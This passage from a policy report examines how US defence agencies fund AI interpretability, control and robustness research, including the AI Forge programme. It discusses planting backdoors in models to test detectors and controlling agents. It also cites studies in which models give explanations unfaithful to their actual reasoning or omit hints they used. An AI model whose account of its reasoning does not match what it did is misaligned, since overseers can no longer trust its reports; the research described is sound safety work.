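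If the university takes a significant part, however, the project already meets the first condition, and the law sets no minimum contribution. Almost any partnership suited to this research will include a university. A younger AI company may well qualify as a nontraditional contractor too. Congress considered widening that category in the 2026 defence act, but Washington Technology's *Expanded ‘non-traditional’ contractor definition dropped from final NDAA* (2025) reports that the final bill left the change out. PolicyRisk's *Authority of the Department of Defense to Carry Out Certain Prototype Projects*, a copy of the prototype rules updated in September 2026, records only a correction to an official's title since 2024.

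For prototypes, cost sharing is mostly negotiated. An agency can still insist on it, and has good reason to, because a company that has invested its own money is less likely to abandon the project.

Computing is harder to value than cash. Suppose the company's $2.5 million of computing is the price it charges customers, but providing it costs the company only $1 million. Counting its $2 million in cash, the company has then put in $3 million, and the government's $4.5 million is 60% of the project's real cost of $7.5 million. The deal looks equal on paper but costs the taxpayer $750,000 more than an equal split of $3.75 million each, so the parties need to set out in the agreement how they will value computing before anyone adds up the shares.

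Under the prototype rules, money that a party spent before the agreement took effect doesn't count towards its share, so a company can't count the cost of training its model, even if the model is its most valuable contribution. There is a narrow exception for costs that arise after negotiations begin. For example, the company can count an engineer's work on a secure server for the project during that time if an official finds in writing that the company did the work in anticipation of the agreement and that it was needed for the project's success.

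In return, the agency can give companies the production contract without another competition if it chose the participants competitively and they complete the prototype successfully. That contract can be worth far more than the research money. This creates a conflict of interest in assurance research, where the most useful result is sometimes that a system isn't ready. A company hoping to sell 1,000 copies of its classifier has little reason to welcome a university partner's evidence that a yellow square makes it fail. Putting the evaluation in a separate agreement that doesn't lead to a production contract would remove much of this conflict.

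Two other rules affect what outsiders can see. Prototype agreements worth more than $5 million must normally let Congress's audit office examine the participants' records, although a company with no other recent agreement of that sort is exempt. For research agreements, the Pentagon can withhold proposals, business plans and confidential technical information from public records requests for five years. This would protect a company that described an unreleased model in a proposal, but it could also delay critics trying to find out what the company offered the Army.

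### Who may use the results

Ownership is only part of the question, because the government usually doesn't need to own software to use it. It needs rights. Under ordinary defence contracts, those rights depend mainly on who paid for the development:

- If the government paid for all of it, it gets unlimited rights and can use the work for any purpose, including giving it to the public.
- If the government and the contractor both paid, it gets government purpose rights. It can share the work with other contractors for government jobs but not for commercial ones. After five years, unless the parties agree on another period, the rights become unlimited.
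- If the contractor paid for all of it, the government gets limited rights in technical data, such as drawings and test results, and restricted rights in software. It can use the work internally, with few exceptions, but generally can't hand it to a competitor.
- If the software is an ordinary commercial product, the government normally accepts the same licence as other customers.

The parties can negotiate something different, and under an other transaction they can start from a blank page.

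One detector may fall into all four grades. A university uses only defence contract money to write the program that searches for suspicious patches. The university and a company split the cost of a module that adapts the program to large models. The company built the connection to its model's internal calculations years ago with its own money, and it sells the model under a standard licence. If the Army later wants another firm to maintain the detector, it can give that firm the search program and the module but not the connection, without which the detector may not run on the model.

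An agency also has to receive the material it has a right to use. If it wants to rerun a detector in five years, the agreement has to require delivery of the code, test data and instructions in a form that somebody else can use. For interpretability research, the agency also has to plan for access to the exact version of the model studied, which the company may have withdrawn by then.

Each party brings existing intellectual property to a project, known as its background intellectual property, such as the company's model, patents and unpublished tools, and the university's earlier inventions. Funding a project normally gives the government no new rights in this property. A university could develop an excellent backdoor detector that nobody can use without infringing a company's older patent. The parties can avoid this by listing their background property at the start and agreeing on licences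 that outlast the project. They should also settle who owns altered copies of the model. If a university plants a backdoor in a company's model to test a detector, the altered copy is useful to other researchers but is still mostly the company's property.

The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets a university keep the inventions that its researchers make with federal contracts, grants or cooperative agreements. The university has to report each invention to the agency, seek a patent if it keeps the rights, and share royalties with the inventors. The government gets a free licence to use the invention or have contractors use it on its behalf, so the Army would owe the university no royalties for putting a patented detector on its drones. If nobody brings the invention into practical use, the agency can "march in" and require the university to license it to others, a power that agencies have almost never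 tried to use. The act doesn't cover other transaction agreements, so the parties to those have to agree on their own terms.

Patents matter less here than in drug research because most interpretability work produces findings, code and test data. No one can patent the discovery that a classifier relied on tyre tracks, though someone might patent a machine that uses that discovery. University policy often determines who owns code. Under the University of Maryland, Baltimore County's *IP Policy FAQs* (2021), for instance, the university owns software that its professors write under a federal grant. To release the software as open source, a professor reports it to the university's technology office and requests the release. The office has to inform the funder.

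National Academies guidance describes two common arrangements for companies that pay for university research: a licence in the research agreement, or an option to take one later. NC State University's *Licensing Options* gives sponsors free use of a project's data and final report for non-commercial purposes, plus the first chance to negotiate a commercial licence. Some of the university's options aren't available for federally funded projects, so a company that co-funds a project with the government may get less control for its money than if it paid alone.

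### JUMP 2.0: companies and DARPA pay together

The Joint University Microelectronics Program, or JUMP, is probably the closest existing model for a lasting research fund with both corporate and military sponsors. The Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC), a non-profit body set up by the chip industry, manages it for DARPA and more than a dozen companies, including defence contractors. The second round, JUMP 2.0, opened seven university centres in January 2023. Their subjects run from new kinds of transistor to the hardware and design of future AI systems (DARPA, 2023).

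NNCI, a network of university nanotechnology facilities, puts the total at $230 million over five years, or about $6.6 million a year for each centre. That is more than four times what an average team gets from the 2026 university grants.

DARPA (2018) expected to provide about 40% of the roughly $200 million for the first JUMP, which began in 2018, so the companies' share was about $120 million over five years. If a dozen companies had split that equally, each would have paid $2 million a year for an early view of $40 million of research a year. SEMATECH gave its members a similar bargain, and such a bargain may be a stronger reason to join than any appeal to national security. If DARPA kept the same share for JUMP 2.0, it is paying about $92 million.

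The Semiconductor Research Corporation's *Joint University Microelectronics Program 2.0 (JUMP 2.0) Research Announcement* (2021) sets out the terms. Universities sign their agreements with the consortium, not with DARPA. Companies and DARPA review the proposals, and the consortium's governing council makes the final choice. Scientific merit ranks first among the criteria and usefulness to the sponsors third, but the sponsors had written the seven themes beforehand. DARPA (2021) said that the final themes would depend on the proposals, but the seven centres kept the seven themes in the announcement.

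Each centre must publish its results, file patents in promising areas, help the sponsors recruit its students and declare any existing intellectual property that could block use of its work. At least a quarter of its professors must be new to SRC, and at least a quarter must be early in their careers. These quotas make it harder for the same few professors to keep getting the money, a common problem in industry consortia.

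JUMP 2.0 also deals sensibly with the risk that a sponsor will lose interest. Its agreements can last up to five years, long enough for a student to finish a doctorate. After two and a half years the sponsors can redirect a centre, but they don't reopen the competition. The budget still depends on progress and available funds, but this arrangement is much better than the six months the Pentagon gave itself to stop using Claude.

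The results are harder to judge. JUMP 2.0 is meant to produce opportunities for the military and industry between 2030 and 2035, so its usefulness is still a forecast. For the earlier centres, Younkin (2023), who was then running SRC, listed 16 DARPA programmes under a heading that credits long-range university research with driving them. SRC managed that research, and the list can't show how many of the programmes DARPA would have started anyway.

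A version of JUMP for AI interpretability would need a different timetable, because JUMP plans its research eight to 12 years ahead. I doubt any AI company knows what sort of model it will be selling in 2035, and a method for explaining today's models could be obsolete long before then. A shared fund would do better to pay for work that stays useful when models change, such as tests of whether an explanation is true.

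### The AI Cyber Challenge: a prize with donated models

DARPA and ARPA-H, the US government's agency for high-risk health research, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Contestants built systems that find and repair security flaws in widely used open-source software without human help. Forty-two teams entered the semifinal, and seven reached the final in August 2025.

The government provided most of the money. DARPA (2024) announced $2 million for each finalist, and DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) lists prizes of $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million for the top three. Another $1.4 million was available to teams that deployed their systems in real critical infrastructure. The prizes total $23.9 million. The winner, Team Atlanta, received $6 million, less than the average university team will receive from the 2026 grants.

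Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave technical support and $350,000 in credits for their language models, or $50,000 per finalist. The credits, worth $1.05 million in total, equalled about 4% of the prize money. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that each team had a budget of $50,000 in model credits and $85,000 in cloud computing for the scored round. The seven teams left most of this unspent. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, they spent $359,000 in total, including $82,000 on language models, which was less than a quarter of their model credits.

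A prize steers research largely through its scoring rules, as a grant programme does through its list of research topics. In one contest, a repair earned up to six points and an input that proved a flaw existed earned up to two, and both earned less the later they were submitted. A team that got half its submissions on a challenge wrong lost only about 6% of its score for that challenge. The light penalty suited a contest meant to encourage experimentation, but a backdoor detector built to the same rules might raise far too many false alarms for an officer to use.

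The organisers also corrected a mistake in their semifinal rules, which had let a team submit a repair only for a flaw it had found itself. This penalised systems that were good at repairs but poor at finding flaws. In the final, the organisers tested each repair against the evidence that all the teams had found. They also held three unscored practice rounds, which exposed faults in the teams' systems and in the contest's own systems.

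The finalists found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal. This was probably rapid progress, as DARPA says, but the two rounds used different challenges, and the commercial models improved in between. The totals also combine seven systems, so they overstate what any one of them could do. The teams also found 18 real flaws and produced 11 repairs for them. CyberScoop reports that all 11 were for software written in Java and none for C.

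All seven finalists agreed to release their systems as open source, and four did so on the day of the results. The public therefore got the losing designs as well as the winning one. This is an advantage over a contract, which would have required the agency to pick one design before anyone knew which worked.

The companies gave the contestants their models' answers but not the weights, which a team would need to study a model's internals. The contest's design would carry over well to backdoor detectors, because organisers can plant backdoors much as they planted flaws in software. A prize for explaining a model's decisions is harder to run, because the judges need to know the right explanation to mark the answers. The judges could train small models around mechanisms of their own design, but a method that explains those models may fail on a frontier model.

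## AI Forge: a joint American research forum

AI Forge borrows from several of these arrangements. Like many defence consortia, it brings companies, universities and government agencies together in one forum run by a nonprofit. It picks projects in short rounds with live presentations, as a contest might. Each winning university signs a subcontract, rather than receiving a grant or a prize, for a year of research, which the programme calls a Project Venture.

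### From one sentence to 129 universities

AI Forge began as one sentence in the White House's July 2025 AI strategy, which DARPA reprints in its guide for applicants. The sentence called for DARPA to lead a technology programme on AI interpretability, AI control (making systems reliably do what people intend) and adversarial robustness, with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US standards institute NIST, as partners.

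In January 2026 the programme held a workshop with eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. DARPA reports that they agreed on the main research problems, but it names none of the companies. It also consulted the people who wrote the White House strategy.

On 1 June DARPA and NSF published 15 research challenges, five on each of the three subjects. The same day, DARPA's *Request for Information* (2026) gave American universities three weeks to describe what they could contribute. Each university could send one reply of up to eight pages, approved by its provost, vice president for research or someone of similar rank. DARPA asked about the university's computing facilities and past research, and which of the three subjects interested it most.

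DARPA also asked whether each university had ever signed a subcontract containing the government's standard clauses within 30 days of selection. If not, the university had to explain which terms had slowed it down, such as rules on inventions or publication. DARPA told universities that would not share their intellectual property with the forum not to reply.

Nearly 130 universities replied, which shows that many were willing to consider the terms on sharing. DARPA treats the replies as proof of urgent national demand for the programme, but they are weak evidence of that because they were short and committed the universities to nothing.

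The forum had 129 participating institutions by 26 August, according to *About AI Forge*, a page by GovSignals, the company that runs the forum's website. The participants include MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley, the military academy at West Point and much smaller institutions such as Capitol Technology University. Stanford and Princeton are not on the list, and GovSignals gives no reason. A university doesn't need an existing federal contract to join.

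### Who runs the forum

Riverside Research, a defence research nonprofit, administers the forum. It sends out the call for proposals, tells teams whether they have won and negotiates their subcontracts. GovSignals supplies the software that agencies use to review proposals and teams use to manage their projects. The forum's Governing Council chooses which teams may present their ideas, picks the winners and watches their final demonstrations.

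GovSignals doesn't list the council's members, so outsiders can't tell whether AI companies have a vote. NSF said in June that universities, industry and government would together "fund, guide and manage" the research, which suggests a substantial role for companies. DARPA warned universities that company experts would be able to read their June replies once the companies joined the forum.

Giving companies a vote on the council would create a conflict of interest. Suppose the team with the backdoor detector proposes to test it on a company's unreleased model. If that company has a seat on the council, it can vote against the project, or learn what the team plans to look for and remove the flaw before the test. Removing the flaw would be useful, but the team would not learn whether its detector could have found it. Excluding companies from the council would solve this problem but give them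 less reason to contribute. Requiring members to withdraw from decisions about their own products would be a reasonable compromise.

GovSignals lists 13 government sponsors, including the Army, Navy and Air Force, Cyber Command, Special Operations Command and IARPA, the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA. Two sponsors have since changed their names. CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reported in November that the Pentagon's chief AI office had become the SIO on President Trump's orders.

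Vincent also reported that experts were urging the Pentagon to publish as much about the new office as it had about the old one. A central AI office is one of the most likely users of AI Forge's results, so if the new office publishes less about its work, outsiders will find it harder to tell whether an AI Forge project changed anything.

### From abstract to demonstration

The backdoor team must first compete within its own university, because each university may submit only one abstract per round, and that abstract must address one challenge. Carnegie Mellon has dozens of AI research groups but gets one entry, the same as a college with a single group. If a university sends several abstracts, the reviewers read only the first that meets the rules. Researchers can submit directly, but they need a letter of endorsement from the administration, so administrators probably decide which team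 goes forward.

Researchers can get around the limit by co-leading abstracts from other universities. They may co-lead any number of these without using up their own institution's entry. If Carnegie Mellon endorses a different group, the backdoor team can still join a proposal from Pittsburgh.

The abstract is limited to five pages, but the submission also includes CVs, a staffing and cost estimate, a list of existing intellectual property and forms for any foreign participants. One person must lead the project and spend at least 20% of their time on it for the full year. The team may include consultants and companies if Riverside Research approves them.

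It may not include the national laboratories or the specialised defence research centres attached to universities. This is a little surprising, because in June DARPA had asked universities to describe their ties to such centres as a source of engineering help with large-scale computing. A university whose best AI engineers work in such a centre now has to apply without them.

Riverside Research passes the abstracts to the Governing Council, which invites selected teams to Pitch Day. Each team's leader or a co-leader must present the project, preferably in person. The university normally pays for the trip, whether or not its team wins. The council then chooses the winners, and Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each winning university. The subcontract imposes rules on nationality and on safeguarding government information.

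DARPA ran a similar event in December 2024, a pitch day on AI and biotechnology where it chose 42 projects from 77 presenters and signed agreements the same day (DARPA, 2024). In AI Forge, negotiations start only after the final selection, so awards will probably take longer, though DARPA's question about 30-day subcontracts suggests that it wants them within about a month.

DARPA expects to make only "several" awards a year, and nobody has published how many teams will reach Pitch Day. If all 129 institutions submitted an abstract in one round and the council funded six, about one in 21 would win. The Pentagon's 2026 grants for large university teams had a similar success rate, with 20 of 451 short proposals winning.

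The winners have 12 months to do the research and demonstrate the results to the council. For the detector, a year is probably enough to plant backdoors in public models, run the search for suspicious patches and measure how often it raises false alarms. A year is too short to train a doctoral student, or to recruit one and have much time left for the research. Teams that already have the right people will have a large advantage.

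The final demonstration could also influence the choice of project. A detector that finds a yellow-square backdoor in front of the council makes a better demonstration than a year of work showing that a popular method of explaining models is unreliable, even though the second result might keep an army from trusting that method. The council can correct for this by telling applicants in advance that it will accept well-supported negative results.

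### Money, computing and licences

DARPA announced in June that projects would cost between $750,000 and $3 million, "or higher", but GovSignals gives a cap of $1.5 million for the first round.

The cap includes overhead, the share of a research budget that a university takes for buildings and administration. If a university adds 55% to all its direct costs, a $1.5 million project leaves about $968,000 for the research itself:

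$1,500,000 ÷ 1.55 ≈ $968,000

At an average of $140,000 a person for salary, benefits and tuition, this pays for about seven people for a year, with nothing left for travel. The annual amount is quite generous. An average team in the 2026 university grants gets the same $1.5 million a year, but for five years.

Teams estimate the computing or commercial model credits their research needs separately from their main cost estimate. The backdoor team might ask for $1.2 million for staff and overhead and list another $400,000 for computing, in which case presumably only the $1.2 million would count towards the cap. Projects have no fixed computing limit, but teams have to justify their estimates.

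Estimating computing separately makes sense because a team that needed a lot of it would otherwise have to hire fewer people. But the separate estimate also makes a project's full cost harder to see. In this example, a project with a $1.2 million budget would cost $1.6 million once computing is included.

In the first round, teams use frontier models and computing only through the cloud. That is enough for research that needs only a model's answers, but research on a model's internal calculations depends on the access the cloud service provides, which is negotiated separately with the company that owns the model.

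GovSignals expects teams to release their results under a permissive open-source licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the code with few conditions. It recommends Apache 2.0, but the government can approve an equivalent. In June, DARPA had suggested the MIT License, which is also permissive but doesn't mention patents. The Apache licence expressly gives users the right to use any of a contributor's patents that the contributed code would otherwise infringe. A company could therefore build the detector into hospital software without worrying that the university would later sue over a patent on the same code.

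The licence doesn't cover patents owned by someone outside the project, or tools that a team member developed earlier and prefers to keep closed. Applicants therefore have to list all the existing intellectual property they plan to use, including work that is already open source. They don't need to search for other people's patents at the abstract stage.

A model company that contributed nothing could add the detector to its own software and sell that to the Pentagon without publishing its changes. This is the free-rider problem that SEMATECH tried to limit by giving its members the results first. AI Forge accepts free-riding in order to spread the results widely, which is the better choice when taxpayers fund the work and the military wants every supplier to use it.

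However, the public may not get everything the forum produces. In its June request, DARPA described intellectual property as shared among the forum's participants, "preferably" under an open licence. An open-source licence gives rights to anyone who has a copy of the code, but it doesn't oblige anyone to post the code online. GovSignals describes a public record of projects and their demonstrated outcomes, but doesn't promise that the record will include all the code and test data.

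It is also unclear whether universities have to contribute money. When applicants asked, GovSignals referred them to the section on award criteria in the full call for proposals. If contributions count toward the award, richer universities have an advantage.

### What the $40 million means

In October 2026 the Department of War and NSF signed a memorandum of understanding on how they intend to work together. The department's announcement, as reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, lists "AI Forge ($40 million)" among the first areas of joint interest. Neither agency appears to have published any other total for the programme.

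The announcement does not specify who will pay the $40 million or over how many years. In the same paragraph, by contrast, the department commits $200 million of its own money to a network of laboratories that researchers operate remotely, and links that funding to its budget plan for the years from fiscal 2028. The memorandum also makes joint activities subject to each agency's priorities and available resources. The $40 million is therefore best read as a planned size for the programme, which either agency could still change.

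If all the money went to projects at the first-round cap, it would fund 26. It would fund fewer if it also had to cover Riverside Research, GovSignals and the teams' computing. If those took a quarter, it would fund 20.

If the programme funded six projects a year, each at the cap, it would spend $9 million a year on research and the $40 million would last more than four years. At 20 a year, the money would run out in 16 months, even with nothing spent on administration. Six projects a year would support a small community of researchers, while 20 would produce a burst of results and then leave the teams looking for new funding. Both paces are consistent with what the agencies have announced.

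### From 15 challenges to nine

DARPA promised to update the research list every six months. By November 2026 the forum's website had a second list, with nine challenges instead of 15 and a fourth research area, AI assurance. The table describes both lists in plain words, using DARPA's titles for the first and those in GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* for the second.

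| Area | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Find the internal causes of a model's decisions; trace failures that follow long interactions without looking inside the model; automate explanations; explain the actions of AI agents; evaluate AI that makes scientific discoveries | Predict failures as they emerge; establish what caused them |
| AI control | Make models verifiably steerable; record where every component came from; contain agents; correct agents while they work; predict performance on real missions | Keep agents within authorised limits; verify steerability as goals and conditions change; control AI that does research and experiments by itself |
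| Adversarial robustness | Withstand corrupted training data; defend against attackers who adapt; protect groups of agents; secure systems that keep learning; create credible benchmarks | Preserve the mission against adversaries who adapt; keep AI secure and available through compromise and disruption |
| Assurance | No separate area | Verify scientific results that exceed human expertise; keep the case for trusting a system up to date |

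Much of the new assurance area comes from the first list. The work on scientific discovery was previously under interpretability, where it fitted badly because checking whether an AI system's new chemical theory is correct is different from finding out how the system produced it. Predicting performance on missions was previously under AI control. Putting the two together makes sense because both concern how much evidence is enough to trust a result or a system.

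The clearest addition is a separate challenge on controlling AI that does its own research. In June, DARPA had raised this danger as one example in its challenge on containing agents.

Several topics no longer appear in any title, including automated explanations, the record of a system's components, systems that keep learning and benchmarks for robustness. The broader headings may still cover them. Benchmarks would be the most serious loss, because without a shared test the council can't easily compare one team's defence with another's. In June, DARPA had named credible benchmarks and common standards among its measures of success.

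The wording has also moved from the researcher's point of view towards the commander's. The first list includes the question of how to scale up causal interpretability, which a specialist would recognise as a research problem. The second includes "Can we detect emerging failures early enough to act", which an officer wants to know, but a researcher must work out which scientific problem stands in the way. Leaving that open could help the council find ideas its members had not thought of, much as the Air Force's open competitions did better than its competitions on narrow topics.

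The broader wording will also make proposals harder to compare. In the first round, the backdoor team clearly fit the challenge on corrupted training data, which asked for tests that reveal a backdoor's effects. Under the second list, it would probably apply to the challenge of keeping AI secure through compromise and disruption. Its detector might then compete with a plan for restoring a command system after a cyberattack, and the council would have to decide which was more valuable without a common measure.

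The changes can't reflect the results of AI Forge research, because no first-round team could have finished a 12-month project by then. If the list keeps changing every six months, a team could win under one list and demonstrate its work two lists later. That is acceptable if it keeps the list up to date with new models, provided the council judges each project by the challenge it set out to solve.

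### What companies contribute

DARPA says companies that join AI Forge can expect more credibility in national security, a say in how the military checks AI systems, and help from university researchers on pre-competitive problems. It does not say how much they will pay. GovSignals' list of participants has sections for government sponsors and universities but none for companies.

This leaves open whether companies are sharing the cost of AI Forge or selling to it. DARPA promises university researchers access to "frontier-scale compute and models", which companies could donate or the government could buy for the teams at the usual price.

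The two closest precedents suggest very different company contributions. In the AI Cyber Challenge, companies donated credits worth about 4% of the prize money. The same proportion of the $40 million in public money would be less than $2 million. In the first round of JUMP, the semiconductor research programme, DARPA expected to pay about 40% of the total and companies the rest. If the $40 million were a 40% share, companies would add $60 million. The agreements have not been published, so any estimate in this range is a guess.

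For interpretability research, access to models may matter more than money. A company that contributes no money but lends a team an engineer and a secure copy of its model might help far more than one that gives $50,000 of credits, at little cost to itself, but refuses to let the team study a model's internal calculations. A useful public account would therefore list the models, the kind of access and how long each company guarantees it.

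The missing list of companies matters most for Anthropic, which remains excluded from the Pentagon's own systems. A university study of Claude wouldn't normally be work on a Pentagon system, but Riverside Research might be reluctant to approve a project that depends on Claude. DARPA has not said publicly whether AI Forge teams can use it.

### Awards so far

There is no public sign that AI Forge had funded any project by late November 2026. Granted AI, a website that lists research grants, gives 24 August as the deadline for the first round, and GovSignals described the round as closed three days later. AI Forge's counters showed no active projects and no published outcomes on 26 August, but that was only two days after the deadline.

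On 25 November the forum's website still listed 23 October as the release date for the next schedule, and neither DARPA nor NSF names a winning team on its programme page. The council may have chosen teams whose subcontracts are still under negotiation, or the round may be running late. If Riverside Research signed the first subcontracts in December 2026, the teams would demonstrate their results around December 2027.

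## Interpretability for operators, and access to company models

Several AI Forge challenges call for interpretability, a word that researchers use for at least four different results. An officer might have to decide whether to send a patrol when a classifier reports a missile launcher in a satellite photograph.

The operator might get a plausible explanation, such as "long tube on a four-axle vehicle", which the system may have composed without any reference to how it reached the verdict. She might get a correlation between input and output, usually a heat map of the photograph that is brightest over the tyre tracks. A causal account would identify the signal inside the model that leads from the tracks to the verdict, and include an experiment to demonstrate the link. Evidence for predicting failure might be a record showing that four in ten alarms over muddy farmland are false, or a warning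 that appears before the classifier makes an error.

Language models easily produce plausible explanations, which makes those explanations risky. In March 2025 Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which examined how one of its Claude models added 36 and 59. One pathway in the model estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in schools. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested models on questions containing hints. When a later Claude model used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. DARPA warns that automating explanations could produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives" and lead people to trust a system too much.

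An officer can predict failures without knowing their mechanism, just as ships' captains corrected their compasses for the iron on board long before anyone could explain magnetism. A correct causal explanation can still be useless to someone with ten seconds to decide. DARPA's first list of challenges leaves room for both predicting failures and explaining their causes.

### Changing a signal inside the model

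A causal experiment on the launcher classifier could go as follows. For each photograph, each layer of the network passes a list of numbers, h, to the next layer.

1. The team collects photographs that differ only in whether they contain tyre tracks, and calculates the average difference between their lists at one layer. Scaled to length one, this difference is a direction, v, that may represent "tyre tracks". The product h·v measures how strongly the signal is present in a photograph.
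2. The team writes down a prediction. If the signal drives the verdict, removing it should cut the launcher score for a muddy farm from 92% to below 30%, but should hardly affect a real launcher parked on dry concrete.
3. The team runs the farm photograph through the network, pauses at that layer and resets the signal to m, its average level in photographs without tracks:

h′ = h − (h·v − m)v

4. The rest of the network continues from h′, and the team compares the new score with its prediction.
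5. As a control, the team makes a change of the same size in a random direction.

Suppose the score falls to 35%, while the random change leaves it at 91%. The signal clearly matters, but the prediction was slightly wrong, so something else in the photograph, perhaps the shape of a barn, also raises the score. The team can then add the signal to a photograph of an empty field. If the classifier then detects a launcher, the signal can produce the mistake by itself.

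The method can mislead in several ways. The direction may represent brown soil as well as tracks. A network may have a second pathway that takes over when the team disables the first, so a small effect doesn't prove that the signal was unimportant. A large change can also push the network into a state that no real photograph would produce, and how it behaves there may be irrelevant to how it behaves in service.

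Erasing the tracks from the photograph is simpler and is enough to show that they affect the model's verdict. The internal experiment also shows how they affect it, and it works for things that can't be erased from an input, such as a language model's tendency to refuse an order. The courts in the Anthropic dispute had no test of that kind.

Anthropic used this kind of intervention on a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers found a signal for Texas partway through the calculation and replaced it with the signal for California, and the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". This is strong evidence that the model used the intermediate step. But Anthropic reported that its tracing method gave a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

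### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

DARPA has already run a large programme on explanations for military users, called Explainable AI. The agency planned it in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, the website for the programme's software toolkit. Under the programme's definition, an explainable system had to give its reasons, describe its strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it would behave in future (Gunning and Aha, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*).

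Eleven teams built systems. A twelfth, at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator. The systems served intelligence analysts, who decide which recommendations from image and video search software to report, and operators of autonomous vehicles, who decide which missions to give the vehicles.

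DARPA expected a trade-off, because the most accurate methods, such as deep neural networks, were often the hardest to explain. It therefore backed three strategies. Some teams modified neural networks so that they learned features a person could recognise. Others used models with a readable structure, such as a list of rules. The third strategy was to observe how an existing model's answers changed with its inputs and build a simpler approximation of it.

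Charles River Analytics, a research company, led a team that studied what caused a network's outputs. The team looked for the places where the network represented concepts familiar to the user, then systematically included or removed each concept and recorded the effect on the output. Its software turned the results into a narrative.

The evaluators tested the new system with its full explanations, with partial explanations and with none, and compared it with a standard system that gave no explanations. The partial explanations helped them identify which elements were useful. They measured several outcomes separately, including whether users liked an explanation, understood the system, did the task better and trusted the system when they should.

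About 12,700 people took part in the user studies, according to Turek, in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of DARPA slides. Roughly 85% of them worked through the experiments unsupervised, for example on Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. This limits what the results can say about trained soldiers under pressure. The main findings were:

- People preferred systems that explained their decisions.
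- Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need help.
- Explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong, and particularly valuable in unusual cases.
- The effort of interpreting an explanation could make people perform worse.
- Letting users give the system advice raised their trust significantly more than explanations alone.

The findings on unusual cases and mental effort have conflicting implications for the military. Operators most need an explanation when something strange is happening, which is often when they have the least time to read one.

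Some of the programme's best results concerned developers and specialists. One method checked whether a classifier was using the same kind of evidence as in training, and corrected its initial prediction accordingly. This raised accuracy on a set of aircraft photographs from 87.5% to 88.9%, removing about one error in nine. In a medical study, an explanation system showed radiologists examples of what an algorithm had learned about collapsed lungs, a common battlefield injury. The radiologists could then predict the algorithm's output better than they could diagnose the condition. Being able to predict the output helps a doctor decide when to overrule the algorithm, but doesn't by itself improve the diagnosis.

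### Why more trust can be worse

Increased trust is easier to demonstrate than improved performance. Druce, Harradon and Tittle (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested an explanation system for an AI that played a computer game. The system showed users how well the AI was doing, how well it would do in similar situations, and a written account of what this meant. These users trusted and accepted the AI significantly more than users who got no explanation.

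An explanation that makes an operator trust an AI more is useful only if the AI deserves the trust. Suppose an analyst working alone identifies 70% of vehicles correctly, and a classifier identifies 80%. If she follows the classifier 60% of the time, without knowing when it is right, she gets 76% correct. If a persuasive explanation leads her to follow it 90% of the time, she gets 79% correct. If snow then reduces the classifier's accuracy to 40% while hers stays at 70%, following it 60% of the time gives her 52%, and following it 90% of the time gives her 43%. The explanation that raised her accuracy by 3 points before the snow now lowers it by 9.

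Later evidence on performance is mixed. CG3HCI's *New UMUAI Paper* (2025), a research group's summary of its own study, reports that explanations listing the important features did not make people's decisions more accurate. Counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the AI's answer, made people rely more on the AI and reduced their mental effort when it was right, but people found them harder to understand.

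Researchers often don't run such tests. Suh and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre, found that fewer than 1% of papers on explainable AI had evaluated their methods on people.

AI Forge sets a higher standard, which it calls "operational interpretability". DARPA wants methods that suit each user's role, work on large models, and pass tests based on real missions. On a drone, for example, the operator needs a warning within a second or two, the maintenance engineer needs the cause of a failure, and the official who approves the software needs a record that others can check. DARPA also wants to know how internal mechanisms behave under stress and shift during operation, which an experiment using only summer photographs would not show.

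In one fair test of a warning tool, three groups of operators would predict which photographs a classifier would get wrong, using photographs none of them had seen. One group would have the tool, another only the classifier's own confidence score, and the third neither. If the group with the tool did no better than the group with the confidence score, the armed forces would have no reason to put the tool in a cockpit, however accurately it described the network. The test is hard to pass, since even developers often struggle to predict how general-purpose models will behave (*International AI Safety Report*, quoted in Computer Weekly, 2026).

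### Do internal methods beat simpler ones?

Several results in early 2025 cast doubt on the sparse autoencoder, one of the field's most popular tools for studying a model's internals. The signals at any layer of a large model mix many concepts together. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite this mixture as a short list of features, ideally with one for tyre tracks and another for mud. The simplest alternative is a linear probe, which learns from labelled examples a weighted sum of the signals that separates one label from the other.

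*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) compared sparse autoencoders with simpler probes on more than 100 classification tasks, including some with little data or mislabelled examples. Sparse autoencoders did better on individual tasks but gave no consistent advantage. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simple probes were better at detecting harmful requests, including kinds absent from the probes' training data. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

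*AxBench*, by Wu and colleagues (2025), tested methods for steering a model towards a chosen concept by changing its internal signals. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than all of them.

These papers don't show that research on model internals is useless. A linear probe also reads a model's internal signals, so a team that can see only answers can't build one. The steering result is more worrying for researchers who want access, because anyone with a chatbot account can write a prompt. But prompting offers little protection against a model with a hidden reason to disobey.

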